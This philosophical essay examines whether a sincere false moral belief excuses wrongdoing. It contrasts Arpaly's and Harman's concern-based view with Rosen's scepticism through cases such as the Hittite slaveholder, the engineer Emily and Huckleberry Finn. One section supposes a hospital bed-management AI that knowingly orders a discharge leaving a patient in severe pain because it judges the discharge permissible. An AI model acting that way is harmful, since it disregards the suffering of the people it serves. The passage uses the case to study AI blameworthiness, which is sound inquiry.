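# Caring About People or Caring About Morality: What Makes an AI System Blameworthy?

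## What does it mean to care about people de re or about morality de dicto?

A person is blameworthy when she has done something wrong and it is fitting to blame her for it. She can act wrongly without deserving blame, for example because someone forced her or because she could not have known what she was doing. Philosophers call the facts that cancel blame in such cases "excuses", and they disagree about which facts count. Some have recently begun to ask about the blameworthiness of AI systems too.

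One disputed excuse for causing harm is the sincere belief that the act was permissible. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that many people who act on such a belief are blameworthy, even when they took proper care in forming their moral views. One explanation she offers is the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that a wrongdoer is blameworthy if and only if she acted as she did because she cared too little about the things that matter morally. Arpaly means a particular kind of caring, which the Latin terms *de re* and *de dicto* help to specify.

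### Two ways of caring

A man slips on an icy step and cannot get up. Ruth stops because he is in pain. Martin stops because he believes that passers-by ought to help, and he wants to do what he ought to do. Both call an ambulance and wait with him, so nobody watching could tell their motives apart. Suppose a friend then persuades them both that nobody owes anything to strangers. Martin has lost his reason for stopping, and if it was his only one, he will walk past the next man who falls. Ruth still has her reason, because the next man will also be in pain.

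Ruth cares de re (roughly, "about the thing") and Martin cares de dicto ("about what is said"). The terms come from logic, where they mark an ambiguity in reports of what people want. *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* (Howard 2021) illustrates the ambiguity with "Jules wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger". On the de re reading, Jules sees a burger on a plate and wants that one, without knowing what it is called. On the de dicto reading, he has heard of Big Kahuna burgers and wants a burger by that name. "Jules wants to do what's right" is ambiguous in the same way.

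Harman's definitions fit this pattern. A person cares de dicto about morality if she desires to act morally. She cares de re about what is morally significant if, for example, she desires not to cause others' suffering and suffering is in fact morally significant. Which desires count as de re concern therefore depends on which moral theory is true, as Harman accepts. A desire not to break promises counts if breaking a promise is bad in itself, but not if utilitarianism is true and only the balance of well-being over suffering matters.

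De re concern requires more than wanting to do something that happens to be right. Howard recalls Kant's shopkeeper, who charges honest prices because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. On the burger model, he has a de re desire to do right, because what he wants to do happens to be right, but he hardly cares about his customers. The concern Harman and Arpaly mean must be for the features that make an act right or wrong, and for their own sake. (A wrong-making feature is a fact about an act that makes it wrong, for example that it causes pain.) Arpaly therefore describes concern in *Moral Worth* as an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, though she declines to choose among theories of what a desire is.

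De re concern also doesn't have to be about one particular person. Howard points out that the burger sentence has a reading moral philosophers had overlooked, in which Jules craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce, without having a particular one in mind or knowing its name. Ruth may similarly want people not to be in pain, whoever they are, without ever having thought of this as a matter of morality. As Harman and Arpaly use the term, this is de re concern too.

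Most decent people have both kinds of concern, and the two usually lead to the same act. They diverge when someone is mistaken about what is right. In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) imagine a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic because she cares about their well-being, even though she mistakenly believes she ought never to break the university policy that forbids it. Her concern for the students leads her to act rightly, against her own belief about what is right. The wrongdoers who interest Harman are in the reverse position, since they do harm while believing they are doing nothing wrong.

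### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing that they matter

Two different mistakes can leave a person with a clear conscience. One is factual ignorance, which is ignorance of some non-moral fact about the act. In Harman's example, Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. If she is not to blame for the mix-up, it seems she is not to blame for poisoning Bill. An account based on concern can explain why, since Anne may care about Bill as much as anyone could and was only trying to sweeten his coffee.

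Her excuse depends on a false belief, and doubt would not be enough. Harman adds the case of Alice, who thinks there is an even chance that the powder is cyanide and spoons it into Bob's cup anyway. Someone who cared about Bob would have checked what the powder was, and Harman holds Alice directly to blame for poisoning him, even though she does not know that it is poison either.

Moral ignorance is knowing the relevant facts about an act but not knowing that they make it wrong. Harman borrows Gideon Rosen's example of an ancient Hittite slaveholder. In his world, as she describes it, people became slaves by being captured in battle, and nobody thought slaves were an inferior kind of human being. Everyone agreed that being a slave was awful, but no one suggested that keeping slaves was wrong. Such a man could know everything about his slaves' lives and still believe he was acting permissibly.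 Harman stipulates that he cares about being moral and thinks about morality a reasonable amount, so he does not lack de dicto concern.

Rosen thinks a man like this is blameless unless his ignorance results from an earlier wrong that he committed knowingly. Harman thinks he is to blame. On the account she borrows from Arpaly, he differs from Anne because her mistake keeps her from knowing that Bill will die, whereas he knows what happens to the slaves and their misery does not move him enough to stop.

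Real cases can be harder to classify, because a moral mistake may rest on a factual one. Suppose a surgeon has read in every textbook that newborn babies feel no pain, and therefore sees nothing wrong with operating on them without anaesthetic. She holds this false moral belief only because the textbooks are wrong. Harman says that when a blameless factual error produces a false moral belief, the belief does not involve caring too little about what matters.

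### What an act expresses, and two kinds of blame

The wider idea here is quality of will, which is the good will, ill will or lack of good will towards others that an act expresses. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) explain it with the example of two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it because somebody pushed her, and Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally in both cases, but only Babila's act expresses something morally relevant about her.

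Most wrongdoing probably falls between malice and accident. Arpaly imagines that Jeanne is very rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne comes from a place where people often say "shut up" and has never met anyone who minded it, the hurt is an accident. If she enjoys making people suffer, she shows ill will. But she may just be letting off steam after a long day, able to see that Joseph will be hurt but not caring enough to stop. Arpaly calls this a lack of good will and considers it blameworthy, though less so than cruelty when other things are equal. But she thinks indifference deep enough to let someone kill for profit is much worse than enjoying making one's subordinates nervous.

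Calling Babila blameworthy can mean two things, which the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished in 1996. Responsibility as attributability means that the act reflects on the agent, so a negative moral assessment of her is fitting. You may judge Babila cruel and disapprove of what she did. Altehenger and colleagues hold that this response need not involve anger or resentment but still counts as blame, because it is a way to protest her conduct and make your values clear. Responsibility as accountability means that resentment, demands or sanctions are also fitting. You may resent Babila, insist on an apology, or perhaps have her penalized.

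According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry, the reason to distinguish attributability from accountability is that demands and penalties raise questions of fairness that a mere assessment does not. Watson thought that a person might truly be cruel, yet have grown up in such squalor that it would be harsh to hold him to standards he had little chance to learn to respect. Attributionists think that once an act reflects on the agent in the right way, nothing more is needed to hold her accountable. The entry lists Arpaly's 2003 book among attributionist works, with the caveat that the label fits some authors better than others. Altehenger and colleagues read her later work with Timothy Schroeder as keeping the two senses distinct. So an argument that somebody cared too little may establish attributability without settling accountability.

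### Where the idea came from

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson considered whether blame could survive if determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, were true. It hurts just as much when someone treads on your hand by accident as when he does it in contempt, but you resent the contempt in a way you don't resent the accident, because resentment is a reaction to "the quality of others' wills towards us". Jonathan Bennett contrasted concern for a person with principle in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Mark Twain's Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing it wicked, and Bennett took this as a victory of sympathy, meaning fellow-feeling of any sort, over a bad morality. Michael Smith applied the terms *de re* and *de dicto* to moral motivation in *The Moral Problem* (1994), as part of a dispute about whether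 moral judgments move people to act by themselves. He wrote that good people care directly about such things as honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, and that caring only about doing what one believes right, as such, is "a fetish or moral vice". Arpaly made the contrast part of a theory of praise and blame in *Moral Worth* (2002) and *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Harman then applied that theory to wrongdoers who believe they are acting rightly, and extended it from their acts to their beliefs.

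Philosophers have never generally accepted Smith's charge of fetishism. Irene Bosco (2025) replies in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* that nobody finds it perverse to want to do whatever is healthy, and that the wish to do right is sometimes what gets a person to act well. Bosco may be right about this without undermining Arpaly's account of blame. Arpaly can grant that Martin's motive is respectable, but she has to deny that a wish to do right, however earnest, makes up for indifference to the person one harms.

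### Why the question arises for AI systems

Altehenger and colleagues address this question because of self-driving cars, healthcare robots and autonomous weapons, which process information about their surroundings and learn to do things that nobody directly programmed. When such a machine causes unjustified harm, its designers and users may have had too little control over its behaviour, or too little knowledge of it, to be responsible. If the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can themselves be blameworthy, but only in the attributability sense. They do not claim that this settles who should be punished.

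Consider an undramatic case. A hospital uses an AI system to manage its beds. The system records that sending a certain patient home tonight will leave him in severe pain until morning, classifies the discharge as permissible, and issues the order. Suppose that the discharge is wrong. The system made no error about the pain. Its error, if a machine can make one of this kind, lies in the classification, and so it looks more like the slaveholder than like Anne. (It would be otherwise if the system had classified the discharge as permissible because of a false entry saying that a nurse would call with morphine.)

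Whether such a system is to blame depends partly on whether its moral error excuses it. If a false belief about right and wrong excuses a person who formed it in good faith, it is hard to see why it should not excuse a machine.

Another question is whether the system can care about anything at all. Strawson distinguished pleas such as "He didn't know", which excuse a person for one act, from pleas such as "He's only a child", which present him as someone it isn't appropriate to resent at all. Watson called the latter exemptions. We don't call a thermostat callous, because it can't care about anyone. Likewise, the bed manager can have too little concern for the patient only if it is capable of having enough.

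It must also be possible to find out what a system cares about. The entry about severe pain shows that the information reached the system, but not whether it mattered to the system as anything more than another field in the record. The difference between Ruth and Martin became clear only after a friend changed their minds about duty and another man fell on the ice. Someone would have to work out an equivalent test for a machine.

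## Why might a false belief about right and wrong fail to excuse?

Gideon Rosen argues that many people who do terrible things in good conscience are not to blame for them. He begins with people like Anne, who got an ordinary fact wrong, and extends their excuse to people who are wrong about morality. Harman rejects this extension and developed her own view in reply to it.

### Rosen's argument

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the principle that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance. He takes this to cover moral ignorance as well as factual ignorance, and a year later he made it part of a more ambitious argument in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*. As Harman reconstructs it, with Anne as the example, the argument runs roughly as follows:

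1. If Anne is not to blame for believing that the cyanide was sugar, she is not to blame for poisoning Bill.
2. The same goes for anyone who does wrong from ignorance. Her responsibility for the act is *derivative*, which means that she is to blame for the act only because she is to blame for being ignorant.
3. She is to blame for being ignorant only if her ignorance came from breaking a duty to manage her beliefs, for example by not asking an obvious question or not stopping to think.
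4. Breaking that duty was itself something she did or failed to do. Either she knew then that she ought to do otherwise, or she didn't. If she didn't, she was acting from ignorance again, and step 2 applies to the earlier failure.
5. So if she is to blame at all, the chain must lead back to an occasion on which she did wrong while fully aware that she had most reason to do something else. Rosen calls this "clear-eyed akrasia", after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment.
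6. Not knowing that an act is wrong is also a kind of ignorance. So a person who knows all the facts about an act but believes it permissible is blameless too, unless her belief goes back to clear-eyed akrasia.

Hardly anyone disputes the intuition in step 1, and step 5 follows from the earlier steps. The other steps need support, some of which comes from further cases. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), an early set of notes for the argument, illustrates derivative responsibility with Gus, who punches an old lady on the subway while a drug has taken away his self-control. Gus is to blame for the punch if he is a blocked novelist who took the drug to find out what depravity is like, but probably not if somebody drugged him against his will.

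The duty in step 3 is modest. In the same notes, Ed walks through the woods and strays onto your land. He could have checked the property lines at the municipal office before setting out, but nobody expects that of a walker, and he has done enough if he kept an eye out for signs. Suppose that, unknown to Ed, someone has put a map of the property lines in his backpack. He could now very easily find out that he is trespassing, but he has no reason to look, so he is still blameless. For Rosen, Ed's blame depends on what he had a duty to do, which may be much less than what he could have done. The duty is always to do something, never simply to believe something, because Rosen thinks we can be originally to blame only for things that are voluntary in a way that beliefs are not.

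Whether someone is to blame for a mistake can depend on what she did well before it. Suppose a surgeon orders type A blood for a type B patient because she forgot to double-check the chart. She didn't know the blood was wrong, so we have to ask whether she is to blame for not checking the chart. But she wasn't thinking about the chart either, so we have to look for an earlier fault. If she knows she forgets such things, perhaps she should have asked a colleague to remind her. If the lapse was unforeseeable, Rosen's argument implies that she is blameless.

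Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, finds a tension in tracing blame back to an earlier fault in this way. Rosen requires only that a person could reasonably have foreseen where that fault would lead, not that she did. But if she didn't foresee it, she was ignorant of that too, and Rosen thinks blameless ignorance excuses. Miller concludes that those who want to keep the excuse should require actual foresight, which would leave even fewer people to blame.

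Step 6 matters in the case of the slaveholder. Since nobody around him questions slavery, he hasn't ignored any argument against it or broken any duty to manage his beliefs. In the 1999 notes he is a Sumerian lord rather than a Hittite, and Rosen says that only a moral genius would have seen through a practice that everyone accepted. Rosen compares the wrongness of slavery to Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Any rational being could in principle have worked it out, but nobody was at fault for failing to. Rosen does not think that this makes slavery any less wrong. In his view, we may condemn what the lord does and hate that the world contains so much injustice, but we should not hold it against the lord.

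Rosen suspects that the excuse extends further, to some people who don't care about doing right. In his notes, a woman called Bonnie elbows a stranger into the gutter and takes the cab he was waiting for in the rain with his two children. She knows she has no right to it but doesn't care much about him, his children or doing what's right. Rosen suggests that not caring is a kind of ignorance, since Bonnie fails to see how much other people's interests matter. On this view, she is also blameless if she became like that through no fault of her own, for example because a virus rewired her brain. He admits that redescribing her indifference as ignorance is "highly tendentious". The 2004 argument is almost as sweeping. As *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009) explains, its second part holds that we rarely have good enough grounds for saying that a wrongdoer acted in full knowledge, so we can almost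 never be confident that anyone is blameworthy.

Rosen offers Bonnie's indifference as a possible excuse, whereas on Arpaly's account that same indifference is what makes her blameworthy.

### Ignorance and false belief

Harman's first objection is that ignorance by itself does not excuse anyone. She takes the point from Alexander Guerrero and illustrates it with Alice, who thought there was an even chance that the powder was cyanide. We can blame Alice without knowing how she came to be unsure, because it was wrong to give Bob the powder while she was unsure. Step 2 is therefore false as stated. At most, a false belief excuses someone, such as Anne's belief that the powder is sugar.

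The correction also matters for moral mistakes. Many people do wrong without any settled view about whether they are doing wrong, and they can no longer plead that they didn't know. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, remarks that if you knew you had a permissible alternative, it would be a poor defence to say you had thought your act only 30 per cent likely to be wrong.

It also interrupts the regress. Suppose a doctor forgets to check a chart, prescribes an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic, and the patient dies. Rosen treats this as wrongdoing from ignorance, so he has to look for some earlier fault. But the doctor believes that she ought to check the chart and forgets to, so she has no false belief that she may skip it. Harman says only that Rosen has given us no reason to think the doctor blameless, and the same is true of people who forget to take proper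 care over their beliefs.

Rosen later granted that ignorance is no excuse in cases like Alice's, and in conversation with Harman he suggested revising his principle. An act is objectively wrong if it is wrong given how things really are, and subjectively wrong if it is wrong given everything the agent believes and suspects. Under the revised principle, someone who doesn't know that her act is wrong in either sense is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing. Alice knows that it is wrong to take an even chance of poisoning someone, so the principle no longer excuses her. Harman replies that a person might also be unsure whether her act is subjectively wrong, and still be to blame for going ahead if she knew that she had an acceptable alternative.

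Other critics had attacked the claim that all blame goes back to clear-eyed akrasia. Michele Moody-Adams pointed out that many accepted wrongs benefit the people who accept them, and that these people may unknowingly avoid finding out the truth. William FitzPatrick argued that a person can be to blame for careless thinking if we could reasonably have expected better of him. Harman finds both points persuasive but thinks Rosen could still hold the core of his position, that a wrongdoer is blameless if he has a false belief that, if true, would make his act permissible, provided that he did not get it through careless thinking or a wish not to know.

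Even this narrower claim would excuse a great many people if Harman is right that many people think carefully about a moral question and still get it wrong. She imagines a businessman with ruthless methods. His brother's criticism of them bothers him, and he discusses it at length with his brother and others. He eventually decides that the economy does better when companies maximise profits, and that progress always has casualties. He has thought about his work more than most of us think about ours, and he is still wrong. Harman believes that such people are common because moral questions are hard and careful thought does not guarantee the right answer.

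### What Anne's innocence shows

Harman then asks what we may infer from the fact that Anne is blameless. She states two possible lessons.

According to the Weaker Lesson, if a person does wrong while holding a false belief, and her act would have been permissible had the belief been true, then any blame she bears for the act must come from her blame for the belief. This is weaker than Rosen's step 2 because it covers only false beliefs, not every kind of ignorance. Anne's case fits, because there is nothing wrong with putting sugar in coffee. The slaveholder's case fits too, because if slavery were permissible, as he believes, he would be doing no wrong.

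According to what Harman calls the Right Lesson, we have to consider everything the person believes. If nothing in her state of mind can ground blame for the act, she can be to blame for it only because she is to blame for being in that state. Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning Bill or that she is risking it, so nothing in her state of mind can ground blame. The slaveholder knows that he is enslaving someone, and Harman holds that this knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy, whatever he believes about the morality of it.

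As Harman says, Rosen can also accept the Right Lesson. He would add that knowing you are enslaving someone doesn't make you blameworthy unless you also know that it is wrong. So the Right Lesson doesn't settle who is correct about the slaveholder, but it shows where they disagree, and it means that Anne's case supports neither side.

Anne is ignorant of two things. She doesn't know that she is poisoning Bill, and she doesn't know that she is doing anything wrong. Either could explain why she is excused. Harman argues in the 2015 paper that the first explains it fully, so Anne's case gives us no reason to think that the second also excuses. The slaveholder is ignorant only in the second way. Anyone who thinks this is enough to excuse him needs a reason other than Anne's case.

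This part of her reply is an argument rather than an appeal to intuition, and I see no good answer to it for anyone who relies on Anne alone.

But this argument only removes a reason for thinking that moral ignorance excuses, without giving any reason to think it doesn't. Rosen also didn't rely on Anne's case alone. He asks us to consider the slaveholder directly, and what it would have taken for him to know better.

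Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, considers a subtler argument that moral mistakes excuse as factual ones do. Evan, a doctor, can give his patient medicine A, which will cure her with an unpleasant side effect. He also has B and C. One would cure her with no side effects and the other would kill her, but he can't tell which is which. Evan gives her A. He knows A is not the best medicine, so he knows he is doing something objectively wrong, yet he is obviously blameless. The best explanation seems to be that he did nothing subjectively wrong, which also explains Anne's innocence. Someone might then add that doing what you believe is permissible is never subjectively wrong, and conclude that the slaveholder is blameless.

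Harman accepts that blame requires subjective wrongdoing (or earlier carelessness about one's beliefs), but she says that the added premise begs the question. The dispute is about whether a man's moral beliefs can make it subjectively permissible for him to knowingly enslave people. Her objection is fair, but her own answer is no better supported at this point. She holds that what a person subjectively ought to do depends on his beliefs about the facts, and that his moral beliefs count only as evidence about those facts. Her opponents hold that moral beliefs count in their own right.

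The remaining approach is to judge whether the people in particular cases are to blame, which Harman says openly is her method. In one of her cases, a member of a Mafia family kills a shop owner for refusing to pay protection money. In another, a gang member avenges a friend by killing someone from the rival gang who had no part in the friend's death. Both men are sure that they are doing their duty. They have heard that other people disagree, but think those people have fallen for a soft morality of loving everyone. Harman considers both men clearly blameworthy, because they know that they are killing innocent people.

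Most readers will probably agree with Harman about the killers, but it is less clear why. The Mafia man's belief is very convenient for him, and it is hard to imagine him without suspecting that he has deliberately avoided thinking too much about the shop owner. Harman stipulates that he has thought about morality a reasonable amount and in good faith. But our intuitions about a case don't always take account of what is stipulated, and some of our anger at him may be anger at self-deception that the stipulation rules out.

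Rosen and Harman disagree about a milder case. An American father in the early 1950s saves to send his sons to college but saves nothing for his daughters, because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is how things are done. Rosen thinks it would be unreasonable to blame him, even though his daughters will naturally resent him and it would be unseemly for him to defend himself this way instead of apologising. Harman lists the same father among the people we ordinarily take to be blameworthy, and objects to Rosen's view because it excuses him. Neither has an argument here that should move the other. Rosen focuses on the unusual insight the father would have needed to act differently, while Harman sees a man who knew his daughters were getting less and did not mind enough.

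### A duty to believe the truth

Rosen thinks our duties regarding our beliefs are all duties to do things, such as asking and checking. Harman thinks we also have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on how we act. A person can break this duty no matter how carefully they have thought. The businessman who talked to his brother broke it simply by concluding that ruthlessness is acceptable.

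Harman grants Rosen that it would be odd to blame a man for an act but not for believing it permissible. She thinks he is to blame for both, but denies that he is to blame for the act *because* he is to blame for the belief. She traces both to his caring too little about what matters. Harman takes this account of blame from Arpaly and extends it to beliefs by treating moral belief as itself a way of caring. The Mafia man's killing of the shop owner expresses how little the owner's life means to him, and so does his belief that he may take it for money.

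The duty is only to avoid false moral views and to believe the moral truths relevant to one's own conduct, not to have a view on every moral question. It also gives no grounds for blaming people like the surgeon whose textbooks misled her about newborn babies.

One objection is that some of these beliefs may be reasonable given the person's evidence. A child whose parents and teachers all tell her the same thing about right and wrong seems to have good grounds for believing them, and it sounds harsh to blame her later for acting on a justified belief. Harman doubts that the wrongdoers in her examples have justified beliefs, but she accepts that they are to blame even if they do, and calls it their bad luck to have become people of that kind. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) tries to avoid this conclusion by proposing that anyone who hears a false moral claim from others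 always has enough evidence against it to prevent their testimony from justifying the belief. She presents the proposal as speculative, and it would have to be true even of the Hittite, who never met anyone who doubted slavery.

### From "often" to "never"

In 2011 Harman cautiously concluded that people are "often" blameworthy for failing to believe the relevant moral truths, and she presented Arpaly's account as one way to explain why. At the end of the paper she notes that she has not argued for her view independently. The cases support it if we agree with her about them, but she meant to present it as an alternative to Rosen's picture rather than to establish it.

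Harman makes stronger claims in the later papers. In 2015 she calls killers like the Mafia man "paradigm cases" of blameworthy agents and says without qualification that false moral belief is blameworthy, although she still writes that acts based on it are "often" blameworthy. In *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (2017), she describes her view as being that moral ignorance never excuses. In *Ethics is Hard!* she adopts Arpaly's account and adds that how blameworthy a person is depends on the degree to which the act results from caring too little, and also on how serious the wrong is.

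Harman claims that believing an act permissible never itself helps to excuse it, but she allows for other excuses. Someone with severe depression may care a great deal and be unable to act on it, and a person whose brain a surgeon controls with an implanted device may do things that have nothing to do with what he cares about. Harman would excuse them wholly or in part.

Combined with Arpaly's account, however, the stronger claim requires an assumption that the weaker one did not. If blame always requires too little care, and false moral belief never excuses, then nobody who knows the facts and acts on what he cares about can care enough and simply misjudge what is right. In the 2017 chapter, Harman says only that wrongdoers who believe they are acting rightly "typically" fail to care adequately. If there are exceptions, Arpaly's account would seem to excuse them because they care enough,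 not because of what they believe.

Harman also denies that it is worse to do wrong knowingly, which many people would take for granted. Kurt sincerely opposes same-sex marriage and campaigns successfully to keep it illegal in his state. Louis, a political operative who works for whoever pays most, takes money to help the campaign even though he thinks same-sex couples should be able to marry. Mark, who wants to marry his male partner, has reason to resent both of them for helping to deny him his rights. But Harman argues that he has a further reason to resent Kurt, who, unlike Louis, thinks Mark's relationship is worth less than a marriage between a man and a woman. She concludes that Kurt's sincere belief makes him more blameworthy than Louis.

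The example doesn't show that sincerity makes no difference to blame. Harman has found an extra ground for resenting Kurt, the sincere believer, but someone who disagrees with her can say that Mark may also have an extra ground for resenting Louis, the cynic, who betrays people whose rights he recognises. How the two grounds compare is again a matter of intuition.

### The engineer's mistake

The 2017 chapter raises a difficulty for Harman's position. She wants to say that the slaveholder, whom she now calls Sam, is to blame because he knew that his act had a certain feature, and that feature is enough to make an act wrong. But Emily seems to meet the same condition.

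Emily is an engineer at a building that has partly collapsed in an earthquake, with ten people trapped inside. She has a computer model that shows the exact location of every person and every part of the building, and she knows the relevant physics. She soon finds Plan A, which will save nine of the ten. Plan B would save all ten by removing part of a different wall. She has all the information she needs to work out Plan B, but the reasoning is tricky and she doesn't see it. When the oxygen is about to run out, she goes ahead with Plan A, and one person dies whom Plan B would have saved.

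Nobody would blame Emily. Yet she knew that she was removing this wall, with the people there and the rubble here, under these laws of physics. Together, those details are sufficient to make her act wrong, because any act that fits them lets someone die unnecessarily. So Emily too knew that her act had a feature sufficient to make it wrong. Rosen can say that she is blameless because she didn't know she was doing wrong. Harman can't give that explanation without also excusing Sam.

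Harman could reply that Emily's act is wrong because someone dies unnecessarily, which Emily didn't know, and not because it fits the long description. This reply excuses Emily and still blames Sam, but it fails in the case of Harry, who repeatedly makes sexual advances to Tess, a subordinate who has turned him down every time. He doesn't know that this is sexual harassment, perhaps because he lives before anyone had the concept, or because he thinks harassment means offering someone an explicit deal to sleep with the boss. If his conduct is wrong because it is sexual harassment, then Harry, like Emily, doesn't know the feature that makes his act wrong, and he is excused, which Harman finds unacceptable. She therefore allows that more than one description of an act can make it wrong, so that Harry is to blame because he knows that he keeps pursuing a subordinate who keeps refusing him. But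 then it is hard to deny that the long description of the walls and the people also makes Emily's act wrong.

Harman's last attempt at an explanation is that Sam and Harry go ahead because they care too little about avoiding what they know they are doing, whereas it would be strange to say this of Emily. One might explain this difference by saying that Emily didn't fully understand the long description, since she didn't see what followed from it. Harman objects that Harry didn't fully understand the description of his own conduct either, since he didn't see that it amounted to harassment. She leaves the puzzle unsolved and remains confident of her verdicts on all three people, but acknowledges that others may take the puzzle as a reason to reject her view.

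Abbate (2020), in *On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact*, offers a solution that keeps both of Harman's commitments. She holds that we should always blame the morally ignorant, but should not always blame people who make mistakes of fact in moral situations.

Arpaly's idea that concern is an intrinsic desire suggests one way to defend that combination. An engineer doesn't have to care for its own sake about which wall she removes, because the choice matters only for what happens to the people inside, and Emily cares about them. She didn't realize that removing the wall would kill them, which is a factual mistake like Anne's failure to realize that the powder would kill Bill. Harry made no such mistake. If he had cared about Tess, her repeated refusals would have been enough to stop him, whether or not he had a word for what he was doing.

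This defence works only if Tess's refusals matter in themselves, which they don't if utilitarianism is true. In that case, Harry's knowledge of the refusals is like Emily's knowledge of the walls, and he is to blame only if he also knows, or at least suspects, that he is making Tess miserable.

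## Why does Arpaly put concern for people above the wish to do right?

Arpaly's theory of moral worth covers both praise and blame, and she derives her account of blame from her account of praise. A right act has moral worth when its agent deserves esteem for doing it, and many right acts lack it. Two people may give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. The gifts do equal good, but only the compassionate donor deserves moral credit.

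Kant's shopkeeper, who charges honest prices because it is good for trade, deserves no praise for it. Arpaly argues that we would think no better of him if some invisible hand made the honest price the profitable one every time, so the problem is not just that profit is an unreliable guide to honesty. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal. The novel is a fine one, but what attracts this reader to it has nothing to do with what makes it fine. In the same way, the shopkeeper's reason for charging honest prices has nothing to do with what makes charging them right. Arpaly concludes that people are praiseworthy for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right.

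Arpaly argues that wanting to do right is neither necessary nor sufficient to earn praise, though followers of Kant would say it is necessary.

### Ron and Huck

Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron to show that wanting to do right is not enough. After the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, some people said that the murder was horrible mostly because a Jew had killed a Jew. Ron, who thinks like this, sees nothing wrong with killing people in general, only with killing fellow Jews. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing, but only by a fluke, because the fact that she is Jewish has no moral importance.

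Huckleberry Finn is Ron's opposite, since he does right while sure that he is doing wrong. He believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. He looks for an excuse not to report Jim, finds none, and decides to turn him in. But when slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he blames this on weakness and gives up on learning to do right.

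Bennett attributed Huck's lie to sympathy for Jim. In Arpaly's view, if Huck is merely too soft-hearted to see a man in chains, he has done good by accident. But she thinks he can also be read as "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". Huck has spent a long time talking to Jim, who shares his language, superstitions and ignorance, and has come to perceive Jim as a person like himself without ever thinking it through. At one point he finds himself apologizing to Jim, which would be unthinkable for someone who really saw black people as subhuman. If Huck can't hand Jim over because he sees him as a person, he acts for the reason that makes it right to protect Jim, although he doesn't know that it is a good reason, or even that it is his.

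She thinks such people are common. We all know someone like the student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and loses sleep helping his classmates. We usually regard him as a good person who is bad at philosophy, rather than a bad person who happens to behave well.

### Did Huck see Jim as a person?

Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that the rest of the novel does not support this reading. In the last chapters, which literary scholars call "the evasion", Jim is a prisoner in a plantation cabin. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily let him out, but Tom wants an escape like those in adventure novels, and Huck goes along with it. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck objects to some of Tom's plans as impractical but shows no concern about the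 harm to Jim.

Earlier, when Jim says he means to free his wife and children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns the children. Near the end, when Jim gives up his chance of freedom to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside". Clarke points out that this makes an exception for Jim and leaves Huck's opinion of other black people unchanged. Clarke suggests that on the raft Huck had grasped only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. If so, Huck did not act for the reason that made his act right, and by Arpaly's standard he earned no praise.

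Arpaly's theory doesn't depend on her reading of the novel. She has always said that her verdict depends on what Huck's motives were, and in her recent work she asks readers to agree only that a boy with the motives she describes would deserve esteem. Clarke's second point is harder to set aside. Up to the moment Huck lies to the slave hunters, both accounts of his motives explain what he does equally well. Huck narrates the book, so readers have far more access to his thoughts than we normally have to anyone else's, and they still can't tell which account is true. Even if Arpaly is right about what makes people praiseworthy, her theory will often be hard to apply.

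### How much someone cares

Praise depends on how much a person cares as well as on whether she acts for the right reason. Arpaly describes three people who give to charity. The first would keep giving through a severe depression. The second gives as long as nothing is seriously wrong in her own life. The third gives because a charity happens to call on a Sunday morning and her credit card is within reach of the bed. Arpaly thinks all three act for the same good reason, though Kant might say that their motives differ in kind. She holds that the more it would take to stop someone from giving, the more praise that person deserves.

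Three rough signs of how much a person cares are what it would take to stop her acting on her concern, her emotional life, and what she notices. The thought of doing wrong may distress her, for instance, and she may notice things others miss, as a bird-lover sees the bird on the roof. None of these signs is infallible. Strength of feeling at a given moment can mislead, since a thirsty person may want a drink more vividly than she wants her friends to be well, and still care more about her friends. A record of good behaviour can also mislead. A teacher who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years seems devoted to his students, but we would reconsider if he would have been just as punctual running an unsafe fireworks factory staffed by children.

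This measure explains why people don't always deserve credit for acting against their principles. Joseph Goebbels complained in his diaries of attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he regarded as weakness and overcame quite easily. Arpaly supposes that one evening Goebbels is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he has the same reason as Huck, he earns hardly any praise, because he, unlike Huck, had to be exhausted before he would act on it.

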